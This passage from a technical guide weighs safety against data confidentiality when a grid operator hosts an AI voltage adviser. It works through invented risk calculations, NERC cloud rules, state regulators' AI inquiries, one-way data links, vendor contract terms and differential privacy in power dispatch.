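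Consequence-driven engineering is one way to tell the cases apart. Staff choose the disastrous events, then work out which equipment an attacker would have to misuse to cause each one, and what access and information the attacker would need. That information deserves strong protection. Where possible, engineers also change the equipment so that the attack would fail even if the information leaked.

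IEC 62443 divides a control system into zones and lets an operator set separate targets in each zone for seven kinds of requirement, including data confidentiality and resource availability. A server that stores the network model can have a high confidentiality target, while a voltage controller in a substation has a low one. In its guide to control-system security, the US Department of Defense also explains its priorities separately for each mission objective, including availability, integrity, human safety and environmental safety.

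Ranking by consequences takes more work than ranking by labels, and people can abuse it by inventing a scenario in which almost any document contributes to a blackout. Staff should therefore ask for each step in the scenario and which one the attacker could not take without the document. They also need to avoid counting the same harm twice. If they have already counted the blackout that a leaked network model could cause, only the remaining harm, such as the loss of a trade secret, belongs under confidentiality.

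Consequence-driven engineering is also of limited help when one danger is frequent and the other rare. It largely disregards probability because it assumes that a skilled and patient attacker will get in eventually. That is sensible for deciding what to defend, but the choice between the two advisers depends on how often each danger occurs.

### How bad a leak would have to be

Suppose the grid has 50 dangerous voltage excursions a year. The on-site model misses 4 in 1,000 and the hosted model misses 2 in 1,000. The chance of a serious leak in any year is 0.1 per cent with the on-site model and 1 per cent with the hosted one. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

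The on-site model can then expect 50 × 0.004 = 0.2 misses a year, and the hosted model 50 × 0.002 = 0.1. Assume for the moment that nothing else corrects an excursion that the model misses. Let L be the harm done by one leak, measured in uncorrected excursions, so that L = 5 means that a leak is as bad as five of them. The expected harm per year is

on-site: 0.2 + 0.001L

hosted: 0.1 + 0.01L

Hosting avoids 0.1 misses a year and adds 0.009 leaks, so it is better only if L, the harm of one leak relative to one miss, is less than 0.1 / 0.009, or about 11.

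If the substations have independent protection that catches nine misses in ten, expected uncorrected excursions fall to 0.02 a year with the on-site model and 0.01 with the hosted one. Hosting then avoids only 0.01 a year, and the break-even falls to 0.01 / 0.009, or about 1.1, so the on-site model is the better choice if a leak is more than about 1.1 times as bad as an uncorrected excursion. Good protection makes the AI's accuracy less valuable, which weakens the case for sending data off-site to improve it.

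This conclusion assumes that the protection does not reduce the harm from a leak. If it also prevented nine-tenths of that harm, both sides of the comparison would shrink equally and the choice would be the same as before. It might well prevent less, because a saboteur who had studied the network model could plan around the protection, whereas faults are random.

The operator still has to estimate L. Suppose an uncorrected excursion typically cuts off 20,000 people for half an hour, which is 10,000 person-hours without power. An attack that blacked out all three million people for ten hours would cause 30 million person-hours without power, as much as 3,000 excursions. If one leak in a thousand led to such an attack, L would be 3 and the original calculation would favour hosting. If one leak in a hundred did, L would be 30 and the on-site model would be the better choice. The operator has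 no record of past leaks to show which rate is closer to the truth.

The break-even also moves a good deal when the other assumptions change.

| Assumption changed | Hosting is better if a leak costs less than |
|---|---|
| None | 11 uncorrected excursions |
| Independent protection catches nine misses in ten | 1.1 |
| Hosted leak chance is 0.5 per cent a year | 25 |
| Hosted leak chance is 2 per cent a year | 5.3 |
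| Hosted model misses 3 in 1,000 | 5.6 |
| Both models miss 4 in 1,000 | Hosting is never better |

The miss rates are hard to measure. At 50 excursions a year, the operator needs 20 years to see 1,000. Suppose it waited that long and counted two misses by the hosted model and four by the other. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that favourable to the hosted one would still occur about a third of the time. A vendor can simulate thousands of excursions in an afternoon, but the result depends on how well the simulation represents a bad storm. Misses may also come in clusters, since whatever confuses a model during one excursion may still be there during the next.

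The leak probabilities are even harder to estimate. A chance of 0.1 per cent a year means one leak in a thousand years on average, and no company has run servers long enough to check that figure. A small utility that neglects its software updates may be more likely to leak data than a specialist vendor, in which case hosting with the vendor is better for both safety and confidentiality. L also has to include the harm a stolen network model could do until the grid changes.

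The calculation also leaves out the hosted adviser's need for a working connection, which could decide the choice. If the hosted adviser were unreachable for about 17 hours a year more than the on-site one, and excursions were spread evenly over the year, the operator would go without advice during an extra 0.1 excursions a year, which would cancel the whole benefit of the better model.

The calculation is more useful for finding out which numbers matter than for making the decision. It would be a mistake to choose hosting because somebody estimated L at 9 and the break-even is 11. Here the calculation suggests that the operator should look at its independent protection before spending months comparing the accuracy of two models.

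### Priorities for each function

Functions can fail in different ways even if one vendor supplies them in one package. EEPower's *Arizona's AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need To Prove* (2026), an industry opinion piece, compares a forecasting model and a grid-balancing program that both slowly become less accurate. The forecast leads to a bad purchase of power, while the balancing program can lead to a bad control action within moments. The article argues that regulators should not put the two in the same risk category.

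For the voltage adviser, the operator might set these priorities.

| Function | What comes first | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic voltage controllers in substations | Availability | They are the adviser's fallback |
| Recommendations on the operator's screen | Integrity | Wrong advice can do more harm than no advice |
| Outage notices exchanged with neighbours | Availability and integrity | A missing or false notice makes the neighbours' calculations wrong |
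| Retraining the model | Confidentiality and integrity | A month's delay rarely matters, but the training set holds the network model and the archive |
| Remote support by the vendor | Integrity | A stranger using the connection could alter the model |
| Log of recommendations | Integrity, then confidentiality | Investigators have to trust it, and it reveals much of the network model |

Availability comes first for only two of these functions, and both can run without the vendor seeing any data. The vendor wants most of the data for retraining, which can wait while staff remove any data the model does not need.

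### Who signs off

NIST says senior management should decide how much risk is acceptable, working with whoever oversees risk across the company. An OT cybersecurity manager then turns that decision into a strategy. The team that carries it out should include IT staff, a control engineer, a control-system operator, a security specialist and someone from company-wide risk management. NIST also recommends adding safety experts, because they can tell which software weaknesses could cause an accident.

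A team of this size can easily end up with nobody in charge. Industrial Cyber's *NIST SP 800-82 guidance recognizes importance of bringing about cybersecurity* quotes a critic, Butrimas, who complained that the guidance mentions many company officials without naming one to lead. He expected the job to go to a chief information security officer trained in computer science. He also pointed out that the guidance's summary lists the priorities of office IT, with confidentiality first.

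His worry seems reasonable, because people tend to guard against the failures they will be blamed for. A security chief who signs off alone will be blamed for a leak but not for a missed excursion. The head of the control room has the opposite incentive. The invented operator could have the control room propose the safety limit and the security team estimate what each option discloses, then have one executive who is accountable for both kinds of failure choose. That executive should also record the rejected option and the reasons for rejecting it, so that a successor can tell whether they still hold.

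The executive also has a legal reason to keep a record. According to Mondaq, it is unclear whether a power company faces the same penalties when an AI, rather than a person, makes a decision that breaks a reliability rule. In setting penalties, NERC considers whether management took part in an intentional violation or tried to hide one, whether the company reported itself, and whether it had a compliance programme. Ordinary insurance policies may exclude losses caused by AI. Mondaq advises companies to require human review of safety-critical decisions and to settle in the contract who pays for a data breach. A contract can shift the cost of a breach to the vendor, but it doesn't protect the operator's customers from losing power.

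### What regulators are asking utilities

The public knows little about how utilities make these choices, and several US states have begun asking utilities about them. On 24 March 2026 a member of Arizona's utility regulator opened an inquiry into AI in electricity, gas and water services. The Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opens formal inquiry* (2026) requests information on uses such as forecasting, storm response and buying equipment, and announces a workshop before the end of the year. The announcement only requests answers, although EEPower describes the regulator as "directing" utilities to respond. A utility with problems to report could therefore presumably choose not to respond.

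New York went further on 17 September, when its Public Service Commission ordered electricity, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their policies and procedures for it. The utilities report on themselves, according to Utility Dive's article, although its headline calls the inquiry an audit. The first reports were due within 60 days, and further reports are due twice a year, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). The commission will compare the policies with commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI and use the reports to decide what rules it needs.

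The New York order defines an AI system broadly enough to include software that only makes predictions or recommendations. A utility using software that recommends voltage settings would therefore have to report it even if a person approved every setting. The commission's concerns include data privacy, cyberattacks, misconfigured software and systems that fail under unfamiliar conditions, but the commission does not say which should take priority when they conflict.

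In their public replies, neither National Grid nor Consolidated Edison, which supplies New York City, described how it weighs a safety benefit against a disclosure. National Grid told WXXI News that it has policies and controls to safeguard customer data and comply with the rules. Consolidated Edison told Utility Dive that it uses AI for customer service, inspections and mapping, and to find equipment problems early.

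In October, Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel petitioned the state's utility regulator for a similar review. Keller (2026) reports in *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use* that they cited statements by the utilities Avangrid and Eversource about adopting AI. The petition seeks details of each AI system, the protocols that govern it and the level of human oversight, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). The question about oversight comes closest to showing who makes the decisions, but a company will answer it from its written policy, so a regulator would have to ask night-shift workers to find out what happens on their shifts.

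The inquiries also create a small confidentiality problem, because a full list of a utility's AI systems, with their vendors and the equipment they affect, would interest a saboteur. EEPower suggests that regulators need to know what a system does, what authority it has, how well it has performed and what its logs show, but not how the model is built. This seems a sensible starting point, though the article takes the industry's side. A regulator looking into a suspicious miss rate would probably need to see how the vendor tested the model, and might need some of the test data. It could examine these in confidence.

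### Releasing data in an emergency

Suppose a storm has taken out two lines near the boundary, and an engineer at the neighbouring utility phones to ask which of the operator's switches are open. Releasing this data normally requires a signed request and takes two days.

NIST accepts that a company may have to depart temporarily from its security policy to keep a control system working, but it wants management and the cross-functional team to approve the exception. Nobody can assemble that team during a storm, so management has to approve a rule in advance that the person on shift can apply alone.

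FERC's rules of conduct for transmission companies include an exception of this kind. Staff who run the grid normally may not pass non-public information about it to colleagues who sell power, but they may when this is necessary to keep the grid running or restore it. They must keep a record of the exchange, which they can write afterwards in an emergency.

The invented operator's rule might look like this.

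| Who may release it | What | To whom | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator on shift | Switch positions and live voltages near the boundary | Neighbouring control rooms on an agreed list | Four hours, renewable while the emergency lasts |
| Operator on shift and duty security officer | The part of the network model around the fault | Named engineers at those control rooms | 24 hours, on screen only |
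| Senior manager and duty security officer | The adviser's log for the hours in question | Named staff at the vendor | Seven days, on the operator's own computers |
| Nobody, under this rule | Full network model, generators' offers, household records | Nobody | Not applicable |

The time limits protect less than they appear to, because the operator can close a neighbour's access after four hours, but the neighbour's staff still know what they saw. The shift operator's entry is reasonably safe mainly because switch positions and live voltages soon go out of date. A piece of the network model stays accurate for longer, so it needs a second person's approval and should stay on a screen that the recipient cannot copy from.

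If a rule allows confidential data to be released in an emergency, attackers have a reason to fake one. A caller might claim to be from the neighbouring control room and say it needs the network model to prevent a regional blackout. The operator can first hang up and call back on a number from its own directory, which takes a minute or two. It can then check its own instruments for signs of the emergency. If two lines near the boundary have failed, for example, the power flowing across it will have changed. An attacker who can forge readings might fake that too, so before releasing data that will stay sensitive after the emergency, the operator should ask someone at a substation to read a local meter, or check with a third control room. A request for more than the emergency requires, such as the layout of an entire grid to deal with two failed lines, is also a warning sign.

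The rule still has to cover cases where the phones are down and the operator can't ring back. It could allow the operator to read out a few switch positions over the control rooms' own radio link and require them to refuse everything else. That would give the neighbour what it needs for the next hour, while an impostor would learn little of lasting value.

Most false emergencies will probably come from staff who find the emergency procedure quicker than the normal one. The security team should review each release within a few days and ask which decision the data changed. If the data often changed none, the normal procedure is probably too slow, and fixing it will do more good than reprimanding staff. An alarm from the adviser alone should never trigger a release, because a fault in the model or someone tampering with it could then open the operator's files.

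## Choosing where the AI runs and how data reach it

An emergency rule allows access to the operator's files for a few hours, but the voltage adviser needs data every five minutes all year. The operator therefore has to build a permanent route for the data and decide where it ends. It could end in the control centre, on the vendor's servers, or at a useful point in between.

### Four places for the model

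| Where the AI runs | Who can see the data | If the outside connection fails | How soon an update arrives | Who can diagnose a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the control network | Control-room and OT staff | Nothing changes | Months, because each update needs testing and a planned visit | The operator's engineers, with the vendor on site for faults in the model |
| On the operator's own servers outside the control network | The same people and the operator's IT staff | Advice continues | Weeks | The operator's engineers and IT staff, with the vendor in supervised sessions |
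| In the vendor's cloud | The vendor, its subcontractors and perhaps the company that owns the servers | Advice stops | Hours, perhaps without the operator noticing | The vendor for the model, the operator for everything that feeds it |
| Split: trained in the vendor's cloud, run on the operator's servers | The vendor sees the training data but not the live readings | Advice continues, from a model that slowly goes out of date | Weeks | Both, if they can agree which version was running |

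The times are rough, and a well-staffed IT department could beat them.

Running the AI inside the control network keeps the data with people who already have access to them. It also puts a large piece of software, which the operator's staff did not write, on the same network as the switches, where a flaw in it could directly affect the equipment. The operator has to accept that risk for a small model in a substation controller, which must act too quickly to wait for a distant server. The advisory model has five minutes to respond, so it can run outside the control network.

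For the adviser, the split arrangement shares the wrong data. The vendor gets the network model and the three-year archive for training, while the operator withholds only the short-lived live readings. The operator could reverse this by having the vendor train a general model on invented grids, then finishing the training itself on its own servers. This takes hardware and skilled staff. The finished model would also have to stay on the premises, because fine-tuned models leaked the most in the tests on electricity records.

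An operator can also come to depend on a cloud by accident. CISA and its partners note that some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection. They advise owners to ask whether a vendor's product can run on the premises or without constant access to the vendor's cloud.

### Sending data one way

Unless the AI runs inside the control network, data have to get out without opening a way in. CISA and its partners encourage "push-based" designs, in which the control network sends data out and the AI has no standing access to fetch them. A firewall can enforce this in software, but one wrong rule can undo it. A one-way link, or data diode, enforces it in hardware:

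1. A server in the control network collects the latest state estimate and readings and stamps them with the time.
2. It passes them to a sending computer. Network software normally waits for the far end to confirm each delivery, and no confirmation can cross the link, so the sending computer supplies the confirmations itself.
3. The sending computer repackages the data with sequence numbers and check codes. It usually sends some of the data more than once, because the far end cannot ask for a repeat.
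4. A light source sends the packets down an optical fibre. The far end has a light detector but no light source, so nothing can travel back.
5. A receiving computer discards damaged packets and rebuilds a copy of the data.
6. The AI reads the copy.

A one-way link that copies data from the SCADA system to the AI's server suits monitoring, because a program that forecasts demand or looks for a failing transformer only needs to read data. An intruder who takes over the server can corrupt the copy but cannot reach the SCADA system through the link. For the same reason, the AI cannot send commands back.

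The adviser's recommendations cannot come back over the outward one-way link. Suppose 10 of its 125 settings change each time, and the person on shift reads them from a separate screen and types each one in 20 seconds. Typing then takes 200 of the 300 seconds before the next recommendation, and the person will eventually mistype a setting. The operator could instead install a second one-way link pointing inwards, with a small program that accepts only a time and a list of settings within each device's range. This would block most attacks, but false advice in the right format would still get through, so a person or another program has to check how it would affect the voltage.

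The link can also fail without anyone noticing, because the sending computer gets no confirmation that its data arrived. The adviser should therefore check the time stamps and stop giving advice if the newest reading is too old.

A one-way link protects the grid's integrity but does not keep the data it carries secret. Military users often point the link into a secret network, so that reports can enter and nothing can leave. An infrastructure operator points it outwards and exports data continuously, and anyone who breaks into the receiving server gets them. CISA and its partners recommend an audited holding area between the control network and business networks, where staff can check what leaves.

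### What encryption and authentication add to delay

Encryption hides the contents of a message, while authentication shows who sent it and that nobody has changed it. In the fastest method, the sender uses a secret key to calculate a short code from the message and attaches the code. The receiver repeats the calculation with the same key and compares the results. Digital signatures take much more calculation, but they use a private key for signing and a public one for checking, so receivers can check messages without being able to forge them.

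This matters most for protection relays, the devices that detect short circuits and tell circuit breakers to open. IEC 61850, the international standard for communication in substations, sorts messages by how long they may take. The strictest class allows 3 milliseconds for a trip command, while an operator's command may take 500 milliseconds and an alarm one second. These limits cover processing in the sending and receiving devices as well as transmission between them.

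In the budget below, the relays' processing times are invented, and the other rows follow from message size and network speed.

| Step | Milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Sending relay prepares the message | 0.80 |
| Three network links each transmit 300 bytes at 100 megabits per second | 0.07 |
| Message waits behind one full-size message at each of two switches | 0.24 |
| Signal travels through 1 km of fibre | 0.01 |
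| Receiving relay processes the message | 0.80 |
| Total without security | 1.92 |

About 1.1 milliseconds remain. An authentication code that takes 0.05 milliseconds to calculate at each end brings the total to about 2.0, which is within the limit. A digital signature that takes a relay's small processor 4 milliseconds exceeds the limit by itself. (These times are also invented, and an operator should measure its own relays.) The 2007 edition of the companion security standard, IEC 62351-6, specified digital signatures for these messages and advised against encrypting the most urgent ones. Because signatures can take too long, the 2020 edition uses authentication codes instead. However, every device that shares the key for these codes can also forge messages.

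A remote server is too far away for this job, whatever the security method. Light travels about 200 km through fibre in a millisecond, so a server would have to be within about 300 km for a message to reach it and return in 3 milliseconds, even if it responded instantly.

The adviser's budget looks very different. All its figures are invented.

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Wait for the next set of measurements | up to 4 |
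| State estimation | 20 |
| Encrypt and authenticate, including setting up a new connection | 0.3 |
| Travel to the vendor's cloud and back | 0.2 |
| Model calculates settings | 15 |
| Separate program checks the resulting voltages | 10 |
| Person on shift reads and decides | 90 |
| Substations carry out the commands and confirm them | 30 |
| Total | about 170 |

Securing these messages takes a thousandth of the five minutes, so the operator cannot justify leaving them unprotected for the sake of speed. The distance to the cloud does not matter either.

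Expired certificates are a more likely problem. A certificate is a file that authenticates a public key until a set date, and once it expires, the software may refuse the connection until somebody renews it. CISA (2026) addresses this problem in a guide to applying "zero trust" to OT, published on 29 April with the FBI and the US Departments of War, Energy and State. Under zero trust, a system checks every user and device instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. The guide ranks proof of a message's origin and integrity above secrecy for most OT traffic, partly because equipment that signs messages but leaves them readable can keep working after a certificate expires. That ranking makes sense for commands inside a substation, but it fits the link to the adviser's vendor less well because the data on that link need to stay secret.

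### What companies have chosen

One public example of on-site hosting is Diablo Canyon, a nuclear power station in California. It received eight Nvidia H100 processors at the end of 2024 to run Neutron Enterprise, an AI tool from the start-up Atomic Canyon, according to The Markup's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is being used* (2025). The tool helps workers search the plant's technical documents. Utility Dive reports that Atomic Canyon and the plant's operator, Pacific Gas and Electric, promised lower costs and more efficient work.

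Those reasons explain why the plant wanted the tool but not why it put the processors on site. The export rules on nuclear technology would be a good reason to do so, since a plant that keeps its documents on its own computers has fewer outsiders to check. Searching documents requires no connection to the reactor's controls, so Diablo Canyon offers evidence about protecting data but little evidence about whether AI can safely control a plant. Executives told Utility Dive that the tool might eventually play a more direct part in operations.

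Some smaller power companies run control centres for their generators in the cloud, according to Folkerth (2026), in *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services*. Some of these companies are growing past 1,500 megawatts, the point at which stricter rules apply. Folkerth works for ReliabilityFirst, a regional body that oversees compliance with NERC's standards, and belongs to the team drafting NERC's cloud rules, though he speaks only for himself. He says the industry wants the cloud mostly for practical reasons: software vendors are moving there, and security tools that run on a company's own computers are becoming less capable and more expensive. ReliabilityFirst's *The emerging risk of NOT using cloud services* goes further and presents avoiding the cloud as a risk in itself.

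Large grid operators want the option too. ISO New England, which runs the grid in six states, was among the organisations that asked for the new rules, according to NERC's *Standard Authorization Request* (2024), which set the rules' scope.

### What the rules allow

NERC rates the computer systems that run the high-voltage grid as low, medium or high impact, based on the harm their failure could cause. According to the blog post *What cloud risks does CIP need to address*, more than 100 requirements and parts of requirements apply to medium- and high-impact systems, and a cloud provider cannot supply the evidence needed to show compliance. In January 2026, Alrich wrote in *Waist deep in the Big Muddy* that larger companies therefore cannot monitor or operate the grid from the cloud without risking being found in violation of many of the requirements.

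Folkerth traces the difficulty to the rules' focus on devices. They require a company to identify each programmable device and guard the edge of the network around it, but a cloud customer buys a service and may never know which machine runs it.

NERC's drafting team spent the first eight months of 2025 trying to fit the cloud into the existing standards and gave up because too much would have to change. It is now writing a parallel "100-series" of standards, which sets objectives and lets each company write a security plan showing how it meets them. Companies could keep following the existing standards for systems with no cloud component but would have to follow the new ones for the rest. About 85 companies commented on the idea, mostly favourably, though many worried about keeping two sets of rules indefinitely. The law firm Morgan Lewis expects the change to affect vendor contracts as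 well (*Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

The work is running late. In March the team aimed for a first ballot in September 2026. According to HSI's *NERC CIP 100 Series* (2026), the team was collecting informal comments on draft text until 21 August, with formal voting expected later in the year. On 25 November, Faulhefer's *BCSI in the Cloud* (2026) still described the series as proposed.

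Storing information is easier. Since January 2024, companies have been able to keep protected information about their grid computers with a cloud provider if they control who can use it, for example by encrypting it and holding the keys themselves. This helps with backups but not with a hosted adviser, because an ordinary AI model needs readable data. Faulhefer warns that a provider that can decrypt the data probably counts as having access to it. Methods for calculating on encrypted data have serious drawbacks.

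NERC's strict rules cover a computer if its failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. The invented operator's software could well qualify, even with a person approving each recommendation, because it issues one every five minutes and any of them could be wrong. If it does, hosting it in the vendor's cloud would be a compliance risk under the present rules. Moving it to the operator's own server outside the control network would not exempt it, so that server would need its own guarded perimeter.

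The US Department of Energy published a voluntary guide to cloud services for OT on 1 December 2026. According to Ampyx Cyber's *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile* (2026), companies use the guide to make a formal decision on whether to proceed, and "no change" is a legitimate result. The guide's disclaimer rules out regulatory use, so following it would not resolve the operator's difficulty with NERC.

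### How these arrangements fail

The earlier comparison of the two advisers spread dangerous voltage excursions evenly over the year, but storms cluster them. Suppose one storm brings down the operator's internet connection along with several power lines, and 5 of the year's 50 excursions happen before the connection returns. The hosted adviser would give no advice on any of them. Its better model was expected to avoid 0.1 misses a year, so one such storm every fifty years would cancel that benefit if nothing else corrected the excursions. A second connection helps only if it does not share the first one's cables or power supply.

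A model on the operator's own server keeps working in the storm but may be out of date. CISA and its partners warn that models can become less accurate when the process changes. Suppose the operator opens a new transmission line in March and the next update is due in June. The adviser's network model may include the line, but the AI has never trained on a grid that has it, so it recommends too many capacitor banks. This sets off no alarm, but the operator can catch it by comparing the voltages the adviser predicts with those measured after each accepted recommendation. If the typical error rises from 0.4 kV to 1.5 kV, staff should stop using the advice until they know why.

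Leaving vendor access open is perhaps the most common failure. pv magazine USA's *Navigating the new NERC requirements for vendor remote access* (2026) describes permanent vendor tunnels into solar, wind and battery sites, and firewall rules that nobody has looked at since the site opened. Some companies cannot tell whether a vendor is connected. Since 1 April 2026, NERC standard CIP-003-9 has required companies to know when vendors are connected to low-impact systems. The standard excludes one-way data flows, which gives smaller sites another reason to use them. In Help Net Security's *The energy sector's OT cybersecurity talent is retiring* (2026), Marco Ayala, a consultant who inspects plants, reports that staff stop noticing "temporary" network connections.

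Closing all remote access would make faults harder to repair. Shankar Somasundaram, whose company sells inventories of connected devices, told Help Net Security that critical systems often need an engineer from the original supplier on site, who may take two weeks to arrive. He has an interest in making recovery sound difficult, but there is a real trade-off between restricting access and repairing faults quickly. The zero-trust guide suggests opening vendor access only for a defined maintenance window and recording the session. For the adviser, a member of the operator's staff could open and watch each session, and the connection would close after two hours unless that person renewed it.

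### What to put in the contract

Given the present rules and the risk from storms, the operator's best choice is probably to run the adviser on its own guarded server outside the control network, with one-way links in each direction. The vendor would still handle some data during support and retraining, so the contract has to limit how it may use that data. According to NERC's *Meeting Notes* (2025), the drafters concluded that some of the access rules for cloud services would be better handled by contracts than by a standard. The Department of Energy's guide includes 56 lists of security measures for cloud providers, which a buyer can give to a vendor.

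Some of the terms below follow advice from CISA and its partners. The others apply the same approach to the adviser.

| Term | What the vendor agrees to |
|---|---|
| Use of data | Use the operator's data only for this operator's adviser, and train nothing for other customers on them without written consent |
| Place and people | Name the countries, data centres and subcontractors involved, and ask before changing them |
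| Encryption keys | Leave the keys to stored data with the operator, which can withdraw them |
| Updates | Install nothing until the operator has tested it |
| Warnings | Report any sign that the AI can give bad advice, including signs found at another customer's site |
| Switching off | Let the operator disable the AI without losing the rest of the product |
| Investigations | Supply logs and test records to the operator, its regulator and accident investigators |
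| End of contract | Return the logs, then delete the data, backups and trained models by a set date |

The vendor will probably resist the limit on training, because data from real grids are scarce and would improve its product for all its customers. It may offer the operator a discount to drop the limit. The operator should then ask the vendor to train on a reduced dataset, and compare the discount with the harm the full dataset could do if it leaked.

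## Protecting data with noise, local training or encryption, and the cost in safety

A contract protects the operator's data only if the vendor keeps to it, but some technical methods limit what a vendor or neighbouring utility can learn even if it breaks an agreement. An operator can add random noise to data before releasing them, train a model on its own systems and share only what the model has learned, or let others compute on the data without decrypting them. These methods can make an AI less accurate, slow it down or hide its mistakes, so they can use up part of the risk that the operator's safety limit allows.

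### Differential privacy

Suppose a neighbouring utility tells the transmission operator every five minutes how much power it will draw over a shared line. It does not want anyone to work out from this figure whether a particular factory, which uses up to 5 megawatts (MW), is running. It therefore adds a random number to the figure before sending it. (The utility and its figures are invented.)

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on what such an output reveals about one party's data. Let D be the list of the utility's customers and their demands, and let D′ be the same list with one customer's demand changed by at most 5 MW. Let M be the whole procedure that turns a list into a published figure, including the noise. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair of lists and every set S of possible results,

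Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A small ε (epsilon) means strong privacy. At ε = 0, each result is as likely when the factory is running as when it is idle, so the figure reveals nothing about the factory. At ε = 1, a result can be at most 2.7 times as likely in one case as in the other. Someone who had thought the two cases equally likely could become at most 73 per cent sure of either. At ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, which barely limits what someone could infer.

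Dvorkin, Fioretto and colleagues (2020) point out in *Differentially Private Optimal Power Flow for Distribution Grids* that the differential privacy guarantee holds even if the listener already knows every other customer's demand. But it covers only differences up to the stated size, so noise that hides a 5 MW factory would not hide a 200 MW smelter. Wu and Dvorkin (2025) explain in *Synthesizing Grid Data with Cyber Resilience and Privacy Guarantees* that an attacker whose uncertainty about a demand exceeds that size can still learn something from the release.

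The usual way to meet the definition is the Laplace mechanism. The utility first works out the sensitivity, which is the most that the true result can change when one customer's data change. Here it is 5 MW. It then draws noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides, with

noise scale = sensitivity / ε

At ε = 1, the scale is 5 MW.

### What noise does to a power line

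The operator sets its generators according to the noisy figure. Suppose this leaves the shared line with 10 MW to spare. If the utility really draws over 10 MW more than it reported, the line is overloaded. For Laplace noise of scale b, the chance of an error larger than m in one particular direction is 0.5 × exp(−m/b), so the chance of an overload is

0.5 × exp(−10/5) = 0.5 × exp(−2) ≈ 6.8 per cent

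If the line stays this close to its limit, a new figure every five minutes means about 20 overloads a day. A line can usually carry a small overload for some minutes while it heats up, so these would not all cause blackouts, but no control room would accept them. To cut the chance of an overload to 0.1 per cent per figure, the operator has to keep about 31 MW to spare (solving 0.5 × exp(−m/5) = 0.001 gives m = 5 × ln 500). It should still expect about two overloads a week.

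| ε | Noise scale | Chance of overload with 10 MW to spare | Spare capacity needed for a 0.1 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 MW | 0.9 per cent | 16 MW |
| 1 | 5 MW | 6.8 per cent | 31 MW |
| 0.5 | 10 MW | 18 per cent | 62 MW |
| 0.1 | 50 MW | 41 per cent | 311 MW |

Frequent releases make this worse because the privacy losses add up. If the utility publishes 288 figures a day at ε = 1 each, the simplest accounting gives ε = 288 for the factory's day, which is a meaningless guarantee. Keeping the day's total at 1 would require a noise scale of 1,440 MW on every figure. More refined accounting reduces this to a few hundred megawatts, which would still make the figures useless.

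Adding noise therefore suits statistics that a company publishes occasionally. For live control, the neighbour should send the exact figure over a secure link to the few people and programs that need it.

### Building the noise into the dispatch

A voltage dip on a residential street may show that somebody has plugged in an electric car. Dvorkin, Fioretto and their co-authors wanted to hide customers' demand from anyone who gains unauthorised access to the results of an optimal power flow calculation, but not from the company that runs the grid.

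Adding noise to finished results works badly because the cheapest way to run a grid often lies exactly at a limit. If a generator's power is expensive but it must produce at least 100 MW to keep the grid within its limits, the cheapest setting is 100 MW, and noise pushes the output below that half the time. *Privacy-Preserving Convex Optimization* (2022) illustrates this problem with a similar one-variable example.

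The researchers' solution is to tell the optimisation about the noise in advance. Each generator follows the rule

x̃ = x̄ + Xζ

Here ζ is the noise, x̄ is the list of planned outputs, and X is a table showing how each generator adjusts to the noise. The software chooses x̄ and X together to minimise the expected cost, subject to a chance constraint:

Pr[all limits hold] ≥ 1 − η

where η is the accepted chance of breaking a limit. Another condition makes the adjustments cancel out, so if the noise tells one generator to produce 3 MW more, others produce 3 MW less and supply still equals demand. The software then draws the noise once and calculates the settings. In the one-generator example, with a noise scale of 5 MW and η at 1 per cent, the planned output rises from 100 to about 120 MW. The cost of the extra 20 MW is the price of privacy.

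*Differentially Private Convex Optimization with Feasibility Guarantees* (Dvorkin, Fioretto and colleagues, 2020), an earlier account of the method, notes that the company cannot release every output under this guarantee, because some must stay unreleased to absorb the noise.

*Privacy-Preserving Convex Optimization* compares this method with simpler ones on five standard test grids. The private data were customers' demands, and the released result was the total generation cost. The researchers set ε to 1 and η to 1 per cent, hid differences of 1, 3 or 10 megawatt-hours (MWh) in one demand, and drew the noise 1,000 times. These are the results for a grid with 24 connection points.

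| | 1 MWh hidden | 3 MWh hidden | 10 MWh hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible results, noise added to the demands | 51.5% | 49.9% | 50.3% |
| Impossible results, noise added to the cost | 52.7% | 51.5% | 48.8% |
| Impossible results, noise built into the optimisation | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Extra cost, noise built into the optimisation | 1.7% | 5.1% | 17.1% |

An "impossible" result here is a cost that no permitted way of running the grid could produce, such as one below the true minimum. The table therefore does not show that the simpler methods would overload lines half the time. *Privacy-Preserving Convex Optimization*, a poster on the same work by Dvorkin, Fioretto and colleagues, gives 0.1 per cent for the new method at all three levels. The extra cost varied a lot between grids. Hiding 10 MWh raised the cost by 2.5 per cent on a grid with 89 connection points, but on one with 14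 the software found no solution.

The study of distribution grids is more informative about physical risk because it released the generator settings themselves. It simulated a local network with 14 customers, hid changes of 10 per cent in a customer's demand and set ε at about 1. Adding noise to the finished power flows and then looking for matching generator settings produced none within the limits in 52.1 per cent of 5,000 draws with one protected customer, 87 per cent with two and all of them with five. The study's own method broke a limit in 0.1 per cent of draws with one protected customer and 3.3 per cent with all 14. Protecting everyone raised the expected cost by 8.1 per cent, and by 20.7 per cent on average in the worst tenth of cases. The calculation was still fast, taking 0.037 seconds instead of 0.016.

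A failure rate of 3.3 per cent is still high for live control, because a company that sent out new settings every five minutes would break a limit nine or ten times a day. Redrawing the noise until the settings pass weakens the privacy guarantee, unless the company divides ε among the draws. The earlier account of the method gives the number of draws needed to cut the chance of failure from η to μ as ln μ / ln η, rounded up. Cutting it from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent takes up to three draws, each with a third of ε and so three times the noise.

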